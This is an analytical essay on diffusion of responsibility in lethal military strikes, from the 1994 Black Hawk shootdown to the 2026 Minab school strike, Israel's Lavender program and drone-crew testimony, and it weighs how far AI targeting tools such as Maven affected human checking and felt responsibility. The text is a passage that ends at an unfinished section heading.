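On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected Iraqi Kurds. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks and directs other aircraft, was there to keep the pilots informed. Some of its 19 crew members had talked to the helicopter crews that morning and labelled the helicopters as friendly on their screens. Some heard the fighter pilots describe what they were about to attack, but nobody warned them.

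*Friendly Fire* (2000), by Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, reconstructs the events largely from testimony that investigators had collected. The AWACS crew divided its work by area. An en route controller handled aircraft on their way to the no-fly zone, and a second controller handled those inside it. A senior director supervised both.

1. The helicopters reported to the en route controller as they entered the zone. They should then have switched to the second controller's radio frequency, but Army helicopters usually didn't, and the en route controller didn't tell them to. The controller in charge of the zone therefore wasn't talking to them.
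2. The helicopters flew among mountains and disappeared from the radar. A crew member put an arrow on the senior director's screen to mark where they had last been. The director did nothing about it, and the arrow vanished after a minute. The en route controller later removed the friendly label.
3. The leader of the F-15s reported radar contact with unknown aircraft. The controller in charge of the zone answered at first that he saw nothing there, and later that he had a contact too. He didn't mention any friendly helicopters.
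4. The leader flew past and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq used. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two", meaning that he could see two aircraft, and the leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds. The wingman later said he had not identified them.

Drawing on Darley and Latané's work on bystanders, Snook explains the crew's silence partly by diffusion of responsibility. The helicopters were one controller's responsibility because of their radio frequency and the other's because of their position, and the supervisors could assume that one of the two was following them. Crew members later disagreed about whose job that had been, and some thought Army helicopters weren't the AWACS crew's business at all.

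That last belief isn't quite diffusion. Students in the seizure experiment knew that a man was in trouble and that they could report it. Nothing alerted the AWACS crew in that way, and a controller who believes a task belongs to someone else doesn't see himself as sharing responsibility for it. Nobody measured how responsible the crew felt during the flight. They were also new to the operation and to working together there, so inexperience could explain some of their silence. Snook offers a broader explanation, "practical drift", in which units gradually replace written rules with local habits that work well until the units have to rely on one another.

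The exchange between the two pilots is the clearest example of a check that nobody made. The leader thought that he and his wingman had both identified the helicopters, but only the leader had, and he was wrong. Asking the wingman what type of helicopter he saw might have helped, but a third fighter might not have if its pilot had also answered "Tally two".

### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles full of civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (2011), by the journalist David Cloud, gives the American count as 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages told Cloud that 23 had died. He had obtained a transcript of what a Predator drone's crew said as they followed the vehicles for hours. The US Army also released an inquiry by Major General Timothy McHale.

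Nobody had all the information. The approver, who commanded American soldiers on the ground, knew of intercepted radio messages suggesting that Taliban fighters were gathering, but he couldn't see the drone's video. The Predator crew in Nevada could see it and described it to his team by radio. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed their observations to the crew. Command posts in Afghanistan were supposed to interpret all this information for the approver.

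The screeners noticed children and reported at least one beside a vehicle. A member of the drone crew doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to see children than rifles. By the end of the crew's discussion with the soldiers, the children were being described as adolescents. The soldiers' air controller remarked that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. The approver then authorised the attack, apparently without understanding that the vehicles had turned away from his soldiers.

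McHale found that the crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting had deprived the approver of vital information. He also found that the command posts had failed to give the approver evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were no threat.

Diffusion of responsibility poorly explains the crew's part in this, because they argued with the people who had made the check rather than leaving it to someone else. The transcript suggests that they wanted the vehicles to be a target. The idea fits the command posts better, since their staff had a duty to question the crew's reports and left the approver to rely on those reports. But McHale criticized the posts for working badly, and inexperienced or overstretched staff could have stayed silent without assuming that anyone else had checked.

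Shared video didn't help here, though Cummings thought it might make attacks safer. Several groups could watch it, but the man who had to decide relied on a description of it. After the attack, when women and children became visible, crew members told one another that there had been no way to tell, although the screeners had given them a reason to wait.

### A school on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported two weeks later that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, and American intelligence still listed it as a military target.

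Reports give different death tolls for the Minab school strike. Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A Bloomberg story published by The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

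The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The general who led the inquiry submitted it in April to US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region. A US official told CNN's Cohen that it was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved many layers (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Most of what the public knows therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may work for organisations that would like others to be blamed.

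The New York Times examined satellite pictures and found that a fence separating the building from the base had gone up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. Military Times, citing Reuters, notes that the school also had its own website.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes an analyst who noticed a change at a building and entered a comment in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, and the comment never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

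We don't know what those reviewers looked at. They may have compared the entry with recent pictures and left it unchanged, in which case they missed something fairly plain. Or they may have failed in a very different way, by confirming only that the entry was complete and never asking whether the building was still military.

### Who was meant to check?

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database, and on paper each target in it has an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process said that in this case it was probably the job of either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story. The two organisations may have been unsure whose job it was, or this person may simply not have known.

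The duty to verify the target was more widely shared. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* explains that under American doctrine, Centcom's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander each have part of this duty. The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that imagery specialists and other intelligence staff also reviewed the target. Several further checks were possible, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* and Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor, 2026).

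| Check | Who could have made it | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the target's entry up to date | The DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff | Reviewers left it unchanged for years | Los Angeles Times |
| Comparing old data with newer satellite images | Intelligence officers, using images from a separate mapping agency | In March, investigators couldn't yet explain why nobody had double-checked | The New York Times |
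| Re-verifying targets whose data carried an out-of-date warning | Analysts, if commanders gave them time | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings | Cohen |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence | Centcom | Unclear whether anyone started it | The Decoder |
| Last look at the target, 24 to 48 hours before | Human reviewers | Unclear whether anyone asked for a software comparison of images | Albergotti |
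| Legal review | Military lawyers | A review based on the old classification would have missed the error | Just Security |
| Review of the risk to civilians | Centcom's civilian-harm team | Nobody on the team reviewed the site | The New Indian Express |
| Comparing notes with Israel | Both militaries | Israeli officials said nobody discussed this target with them | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

The Decoder cites a former senior intelligence official who found it unthinkable that a commander would skip the optional vetting on the first day of a campaign. That is a view of what a commander should do, not evidence that anyone at Centcom did the vetting.

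Several of these checks would have helped only if someone had used a source other than the database. Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the military classification stayed high as the target moved from one group to the next. If each group started from the same old entry, their agreement added almost no evidence that the classification was correct. Albergotti similarly argues that a reviewer who doesn't compare the current satellite picture with an older one has little reason to doubt the file's description of the building.

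The civilian-harm team might have started instead by asking who lives or works there. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists such advisers among the improvements American forces had made in recent years. But the Pentagon had cut Centcom's team from ten people to one. One person can't review a thousand targets, even without the social loafing that can occur in a larger team.

### Diffusion, bad data, haste or a choice?

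Everyone agrees that the data were bad, which explains why someone who trusted the database would have approved the strike. It doesn't explain why the entry stayed wrong for about ten years while a school operated openly on the site. Some of the reasons may not be psychological. The Decoder describes the main target database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual updates and whose replacement is years late. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI project, said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

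Haste explains more of what happened in February 2026. Bloomberg's sources said that after negotiations with Iran collapsed, planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays CNN's account that analysts first updated the entries for mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites largely unverified. This was a sensible way to ration time for checking locations, since missile launchers move and buildings don't, but it could miss changes in how a building was used.

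Haste can't explain why reviewers left the entry unchanged between 2019 and the war, though, because nobody had to approve a thousand targets in a few days during that period. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had spent decades preparing targets for a war with Iran. More time in February would have helped only if someone had used it to check sources outside the database.

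CNN's sources describe something closer to a knowing choice. They say the Pentagon's software for developing targets carried alerts that intelligence on some targets was old and needed re-verification, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". If so, this wasn't diffusion of responsibility, because the commanders went ahead despite a warning that the check was missing, rather than assuming that someone else had made it.

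But they chose to accept a risk. The warning concerned the age of the data, and no source claims that it mentioned a school or that any commander knew about one. CNN's account is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, in which people had high confidence in the classification. The warnings may have been too common to alarm anyone. Much of the intelligence for the first targets was more than ten years old, according to Aydogan's summary of CNN's report, so a commander may have seen the same alert repeatedly and ignored it while remaining confident about each building. None of the sources confirms this, and although it would help explain the decision, the decision would have been just as risky.

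The case for diffusion is mostly circumstantial. Many officers shared the duty to verify, the building went through many reviewers, and nobody corrected the mistake, which is what we would expect if each reviewer relied on the others. We would also expect this if each had worked hard with the same bad information. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. An assumption can go unchallenged because people believe a colleague has tested it or because nobody thinks to test it.

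To tell these apart, we would need to know what the reviewers believed about one another's work. Such beliefs are clearer in a case described by the New York Times. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. For Minab, investigators' interviews with service members may show what the reviewers believed, but Cohen's sources said that Centcom allowed only a handful of officers to see the contents.

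On present evidence, an uncorrected entry and a decision to strike before re-verifying it explain the attack well enough without diffusion of responsibility. Diffusion could still help explain why several reviews after 2019 changed nothing, but those reviews are the part of the case the public knows least about.

### Did AI have a part in it?

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, was in heavy use that day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. The Washington Post's sources said Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. But the New York Times reported that Centcom officers had created the coordinates for this strike from the DIA's old data. No public account establishes whether Maven proposed the school, moved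 it up the list or only displayed an existing entry.

In March, most sources played down the role of AI. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. They had a good argument, since the building's classification predated Maven. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information than people can, and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. That may be true if someone had instructed the system to search. But by his account, reviewers normally asked for software to compare images only after they had noticed something odd, so it could help only those who already had doubts.

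Bloomberg's later investigation gives AI a larger role. The Straits Times' version of Bloomberg's October story lists over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images among the contributing causes that Pentagon investigators found. According to The New Indian Express, Bloomberg also found that some military personnel had expected Maven to detect inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

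People who clear AI of blame usually mean that it didn't create the military classification. That can be true even if, as critics of relying on AI argue, it made users less likely to question the classification. Just Security raises the possibility that the software carried an old error into the strike plan with "a false aura of analytical confidence".

If Bloomberg's account of what personnel expected is correct, it is the closest parallel in the Minab reporting to Cummings's idea that a computer becomes another member of the group. Staff would have relied on Maven to test the data, much as the F-15 leader relied on his wingman, while the company that built Maven considered this someone else's job. But the account is second-hand, and it doesn't establish whether those people handled the school or would have looked more closely without the software. It also covers only who was expected to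 check the data, not how responsible anyone felt.

Automation bias is also hard to establish here. Military Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024. These figures measure object recognition in images, but the mistake at Minab was an old label on a fixed building, and no source says that Maven misclassified an image of a school as a naval facility.

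AI may also have contributed by making the scale of the attack possible. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each. But commanders chose the pace, and they could have used the hours the software saved to check the oldest entries. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and look for signs that a target should come off the list, according to The New Indian Express. Adding them is consistent with denying fault, but it suggests that Maven had not been making checks that some of its users expected.

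### The review nobody ordered

American forces assess the results of an attack in three stages. The first two establish such things as whether a weapon hit its intended target. They were complete within a week of the strike and indicated that the United States had struck the school. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence to work out more fully what happened. Cohen's sources said that this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike and that the DIA typically does it, but that nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official, however, told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it.

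Cohen's sources also said that about a year earlier, the DIA had carried out the same kind of review after American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Centcom hadn't expressly asked for it, and the agency assumed the job was its own. The review contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, which angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his post. After Minab, the agency's analysts may therefore have had good reason to wait for a request, even if they knew that such a review was normally their responsibility.

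## What do drone crews and strike-cell staff say about whose decision it was?

Anything the Minab reviewers told investigators is still secret, but people who approved targets or flew drones in other wars have described the work to reporters, and a few have said how far the decisions felt like their own. The most detailed accounts involving targeting software come from Israeli intelligence officers in the Gaza war. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six officers with first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets described the Lavender system.

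### "A stamp of approval"

According to the Lavender sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had marked and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the program's lists wholesale. It was in effect asking them to treat each marking as an order, and it didn't require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had picked someone. At a 10 per cent error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked at the program's peak would not have belonged to Hamas's armed wing. The number could be higher, because staff lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets.

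A senior officer whom the reporters call B. said that for suspected junior militants he checked only that the target was a man, since Hamas's armed wing has no women. Each check took about 20 seconds, and he did dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

That describes the check accurately. It could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake but not a civilian man, and B. said that most of the program's errors involved a militant's phone that had passed to a son, a brother or another man. He may therefore have felt that he contributed nothing because the procedure allowed him to contribute almost nothing. Sixty such checks would take only 20 minutes, so a lack of time in the working day doesn't explain why each was so short. The army had decided that junior militants weren't worth more of an officer's time.

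B. also said he preferred the program's choices to a person's because everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He may have meant that he felt less anguish, that he had more confidence in the choice, or that the choice didn't seem to be his. Only the last is displacement of responsibility, and his remark about the grieving soldier fits the second meaning, confidence, better. He wasn't numb to every death. Before an attack on a Hamas battalion commander, officers knew that more than 100 civilians would die, and B. said that this crossed "some red line" for him.

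Another source added about 1,200 people in a single day to the systems that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. It made sense to him at the time. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he told the reporters. This is the best evidence in either article that something weakened an officer's sense of responsibility and later wore off. But he said he had acted entirely of his own accord, and he didn't suggest that the software had decided. He seems to have missed how much the act mattered, which fits abstraction better than apparent authorship. If the names came from Lavender and its error rate was 10 per cent, about 120 of them were wrong. He may also remember the day differently now that he knows how many people died in the war.

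Other sources talked about human choices. One defended the reliance on Lavender, saying that in a war you accept the risk of attacking the wrong person and "live with it". A source in the earlier article said "everything is intentional", and that when a three-year-old girl dies in her home, someone in the army has decided that her death was acceptable. That view rules out blaming the machine, but it's unclear whether the speaker felt included in "someone in the army".

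Several officers described pressure from their superiors. A member of the army's targeting division compared the division to a factory, where staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and thought the army judged them by how many targets they produced. B. said people shouted at his team to bring more targets. These officers had superiors to obey, so we can't attribute their lack of resistance to the software alone.

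Nearly everything in the Lavender article that sounds like a moral buffer comes from B. The other sources support much of his account of the procedure, but that doesn't show how many of them felt as he did. He also has an interest in playing down his part, because an officer who fears prosecution has reason to say he only rubber-stamped a decision. Yet the officers also volunteered things that someone looking for an excuse would leave out. One said they had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. Anonymity made such admissions safer, but it also keeps outsiders from checking what each officer did.

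The reporter, Yuval Abraham, had publicly called for a ceasefire, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he says he wanted to challenge the idea that crimes in Gaza were exceptions or individual soldiers' mistakes. That gave him a reason to emphasise policy over personal failings, but no obvious reason to help officers blame a program. However, a story about a killing machine attracts more attention than one about lenient rules.

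### The Israeli military's reply

In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that some of the claims were "baseless in fact" and that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It said that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and not a list of people it could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. It "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their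 homes.

In June 2024, the IDF added that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes" (*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*). This could be literally true even if the officers are right, because the order to act on a program's output can come from a commander. The dispute is over whether anyone gave such an order and what analysts did in practice. The IDF mostly answered by describing its rules.

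One of the IDF's denials is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of an Israeli military AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. According to +972 Magazine, he described a program that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, and said that staff set the threshold for an attack. But he also insisted that "people of flesh and blood" made the decisions, and the IDF still maintains that humans make them.

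A later Washington Post investigation described checks that were weaker than before the war but stronger than those B. described. According to an extract on Slashdot, the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the Post that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without confirming the prediction. Practice may have varied between units, so B. and the military may both have described procedures that some units followed. The IDF told the Post that claims that its use of AI endangered lives were "off the mark", according to the NZ Herald.

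*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Another RUSI commentary argues that Israeli lawyers must approve every target and that people order each strike with "full knowledge and consent". Even if that is right, the consent of the people ordering strikes doesn't show how responsible they felt.

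### Later testimony from Gaza

In October 2026, four soldiers described the early months of the war to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. One had helped plan the bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, which targeted a Hamas battalion commander in a tunnel beneath inhabited buildings. In his account, relayed by the Turkish news outlet Anews in *Israeli soldiers say ordered to drop heavy bombs on inhabited Gaza buildings* (2026), intelligence staff had discussed 250 to 300 civilian deaths, so the decision went to the chief of staff. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* adds that the army had calculated about 100 dead or wounded. The army says it replanned the strike several times to reduce harm and didn't expect hundreds of casualties.

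The soldier said he was shocked when the buildings came down, even though he could truthfully have said that the chief of staff made the decision. It is less clear whether he also felt responsible. A strike-cell member involved in the same attack said that "they" chose the buildings and "they" wanted to kill the man, but that "we" didn't evacuate anyone. His pronouns may suggest how he divided the responsibility, but they are weak evidence because he was speaking to a reporter three years later and his words have been translated.

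Strikes expected to harm fewer people didn't need approval from so high up. A soldier in a drone unit said they didn't ask their superiors to approve attacks that put about 20 civilians at risk, according to *Soykırımcı İsrailli askerler, Gazze'de sivillerin bulunduğu binaları bombalama talimatı aldıklarını itiraf etti*, by Turkey's state broadcaster TRT Haber. In these accounts, the soldiers attribute the decisions to commanders and loosened rules. B. might have done the same if he had never used Lavender.

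Commanders may also tell people how to feel. Trew's *Gaza is now like a ‘zombie apocalypse’ says Israeli whistleblower* summarises a 2025 ITV documentary in which soldiers said that drone operators had been told to "be happy" after strikes. The military denies the film's allegations. If operators were told this, their cheerfulness after an attack would be poor evidence that they felt no responsibility for it.

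### Who could approve a strike in Talon Anvil?

The American strike cell Talon Anvil is a useful comparison because accounts of it don't describe software proposing targets. The New York Times revealed the cell's record in *Civilian Deaths Mounted as Secret Unit Pounded ISIS* (2021), drawing on current and former military and intelligence officials. The cell selected targets for the war against Islamic State in Syria between 2014 and 2019. It worked around the clock in three shifts and at times had fewer than 20 members, according to Garland's (2021) summary of the Times report in Stars and Stripes.

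According to The Week, the highest-ranking enlisted Delta Force member on duty, often a sergeant, could order an attack. The Times reported that the strike cell often classed its strikes as self-defence, which exempted them from slower checks. There was little room for diffusion of responsibility over the final decision, because one known person on each shift could make it. The Times's sources said the cell still repeatedly killed farmers, children and families who had no part in the fighting.

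Democracy Now!'s *NYT* (2021) reports that partners in the military and the CIA complained to superiors, who ignored them. Some drone crews refused to drop bombs on questionable targets, according to the Times. Unlike the silent onlookers in bystander experiments, these people acted, but they had no power to stop the strike cell. More objectors wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the people who had that power didn't use it.

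The Times's sources also said that members of the cell sometimes turned a drone's camera away just before a bomb landed. They may have done this to avoid leaving evidence or to avoid watching. Either way, the people who ordered the attack saw less of what it did, and Bandura thinks this weakens the restraint that even a strong sense of responsibility provides.

A former Air Force intelligence officer who worked on hundreds of the cell's missions said its members were "ruthlessly efficient" but made "a lot of bad strikes", according to The New Arab's *Secret US military unit 'killed civilians' in anti-IS operations in Syria, Iraq*. The Times of Israel's *Covert US army unit tasked with fighting IS repeatedly killed civilians* reports that other current and former officials called the civilian deaths collateral damage. These are other people's judgments of the cell, and they don't show whether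 a sergeant who ordered an attack later thought of it as his own decision or as one determined by the rules on self-defence.

### Detachment and guilt among drone crews

In an American Predator or Reaper crew, a pilot flies the drone and fires its missiles, while a sensor operator points the camera and keeps a laser on the target. Analysts elsewhere interpret the video, and someone outside the crew usually authorises the attack. Because the crew acts on human orders and watches the victims, its testimony is good evidence about the effects of distance and orders but weak evidence about the effects of machines that recommend targets.

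Some crew members have described a calm that sounds like a moral buffer. Colonel D. Scott Brenton, who flew Reapers over Afghanistan from New York State, told Elisabeth Bumiller of The New York Times in 2012 that he felt "no emotional attachment to the enemy" and was carrying out a duty. He also described watching mothers with their children and fathers with their families, and waiting to fire until the women and children had gone. Calling a strike a duty can be a way to disown it, but soldiers also regard duties as their own, and Brenton's restraint suggests that he took the decision of when to fire seriously.

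Michael Haas, a former sensor operator, told the Guardian in 2015 that crews learned to think of targets as black blobs on a screen. He compared this to stepping on ants without giving it another thought, and said that colleagues called children "fun-size terrorists". He was describing detachment from the victims, which is different from believing that someone or something else was responsible for killing them. Haas was a public critic of drone warfare by then, so he was looking back on habits he had come to condemn.

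Brandon Bryant, a sensor operator who left the Air Force in 2011, has given the best-known account of guilt. In *Dreams in Infrared* (2012), he told Der Spiegel about a missile he had guided towards a building in Afghanistan. Seconds before it struck, he saw what looked like a child come round the corner. He and the pilot asked in a text chat whether they had killed a child, and somebody they had never met answered that it had been a dog. This official answer would have relieved Bryant of responsibility, but he didn't believe it. When he left, his squadron gave him a document that attributed 1,626 deaths to the missions he had taken part in, and he told GQ he wished he had never seen the total.

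People much further from the weapon can also feel guilt. Cian Westmoreland, a technician, helped build a communications relay at Kandahar in Afghanistan that carried data for air operations. His performance report credited his work with supporting more than 200 enemy kills, and he later said publicly that he felt responsible for civilian deaths among them. Bandura expects intermediaries to find moral disengagement easiest. Westmoreland, who chose no targets and fired no weapons, is a counterexample, though perhaps only because his report put a figure on the kills his work supported.

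Analysts have a different reason to feel guilty, because they interpret the video. Heather Linebaugh, a former imagery analyst, wrote in the Guardian in 2013 that the video was often too poor to tell a weapon from a shovel, and that she and her colleagues kept wondering whether they had helped to kill the right people. She took it for granted that her judgement had affected the outcome.

### How common is distress?

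Bryant, Westmoreland and Linebaugh chose to speak because of what they felt, so their accounts can't show how common those feelings are. The US Air Force has surveyed its crews more systematically. Wayne Chappelle, an Air Force psychologist, led two studies published in 2014, *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in United States Air Force "Drone" Operators* and *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber's *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2013) compared the medical records of drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft. Eyal Press's New York Times Magazine article *The Wounds of the Drone Warrior* (2018) describes later interviews.

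| Study | People | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and Webber | 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft | Mental-health diagnoses and counselling in medical records | No significant difference after adjusting for factors such as age and deployments |
| Chappelle and colleagues, distress survey | 1,094 drone crew members | Questionnaires on distress and post-traumatic stress | 10.7% highly distressed, 1.6% with severe post-traumatic symptoms |
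| Chappelle and colleagues, symptom analysis | 1,084 drone operators | Symptoms matching the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder | 4.3% |
| Interviews described by Press | 141 analysts and officers | Emotional reactions to killing | About three-quarters felt grief, remorse or sadness |

The 4.3 per cent is lower than the 10 to 18 per cent that Chappelle and colleagues cite for troops returning from deployment. A moral buffer could explain the difference, but so could the fact that drone crews were not under fire. Crews may also hide symptoms, since a pilot who reports a mental-health problem to a doctor risks losing permission to fly. About half of those invited answered the distress survey. Crews mostly named understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as the main sources of their stress, rather than killing.

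The post-traumatic stress questionnaire was also poorly suited to detecting guilt, because none of its 17 questions concerned guilt or blame. They covered symptoms such as nightmares, avoidance and being easily startled. A crew member could have blamed himself every day for a family's deaths and still scored low. Psychiatrists didn't add persistent, distorted blame of oneself or others to the diagnostic criteria until 2013.

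Bryant describes something closer to *moral injury*, which is lasting distress after someone does, witnesses or fails to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. It doesn't require physical danger, and the political scientist Christian Enemark argued in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* (2019) that drone operators are therefore vulnerable to it. But much of the work on moral injury in drone crews, such as Lee's research with British Reaper crews, consists of interviews and argument and doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how common it is.

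The interviews that Press describes come closest to one. He reports that many people's reactions lasted a month or more. But the three-quarters figure combines three emotions, and only remorse implies that someone sees the death as partly their own doing. If most of the 141 felt sad and only a few felt remorse, the result would be compatible with a strong moral buffer.

### Before the strike and years after

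Remorse is evidence that the moral buffer isn't complete and permanent, but it is much weaker evidence that people felt responsible when they made the decision. A person might release a weapon feeling that the order came from someone else, then come to regard the act as his own after watching the aftermath or hearing the number of dead. The officer who added 1,200 names described this kind of delay, which would not protect the people killed in the meantime.

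Memory makes the delay hard to study. Someone who now feels guilty may remember doubts he didn't have, or may exaggerate how numb he was to explain how he could have done it. Recordings made at the time are better evidence, which makes the transcript of the Uruzgan crew valuable, although it preserves only what they said to one another and not what they privately felt.

Public testimony also leaves out most of the people whose views matter. Officers who feel justified have little reason to talk to journalists, and those still serving can lose their careers or break secrecy laws if they do. People who refused targets rarely appear, so we don't know whether they felt more responsible than the people who approved targets or just had better information. Commanders who set quotas and thresholds speak through official statements, if at all.

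One such missing witness is the American ground commander at Barisha, in Syria, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that people watching the area had missed, and the commander then called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home, and the US military has rejected his claim. The commander could say whether Maven's detection made the vehicle seem hostile to him, or whether he would also have attacked it if a soldier had spotted it.

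## Who is responsible when no one feels responsible?

When the Israeli intelligence officer B. called himself a stamp of approval, he was describing how his part in the strikes felt. Whether he was responsible for the deaths is a moral and legal question that his feelings can't settle, just as feeling sober doesn't make a drunk driver sober. Feeling guilty doesn't establish responsibility either. The technician Cian Westmoreland felt guilty, but few people would call him a killer for helping to build a communications relay.

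### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing, and blaming the whole organisation, which lets every member off. He preferred to judge each official separately. In his view, officials are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it, by action or inaction, unless they did so in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if they should have known, so an analyst who never opened a video of children entering a building can't plead that she didn't know about them.

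Responsibility also doesn't shrink as more people share it. Some experiments on blame made participants divide 100 per cent of the responsibility, but moral responsibility doesn't have to add up to 100. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to count only one's own share of what a group does. If an analyst and an approver could each have prevented a strike by watching the same video, one person's failure to watch it doesn't reduce the other's responsibility.

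Software increases the number of people involved in an attack. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, lists programmers, engineers, companies, soldiers and political leaders among those who may contribute to what a system does. He also mentions a "problem of many things", because the output may depend on huge amounts of data that no one person knows or controls. This makes it harder for a prosecutor to prove whose error killed a family, but that is a problem of evidence, and it can arise even when several people were clearly at fault.

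### Does an approver close the responsibility gap?

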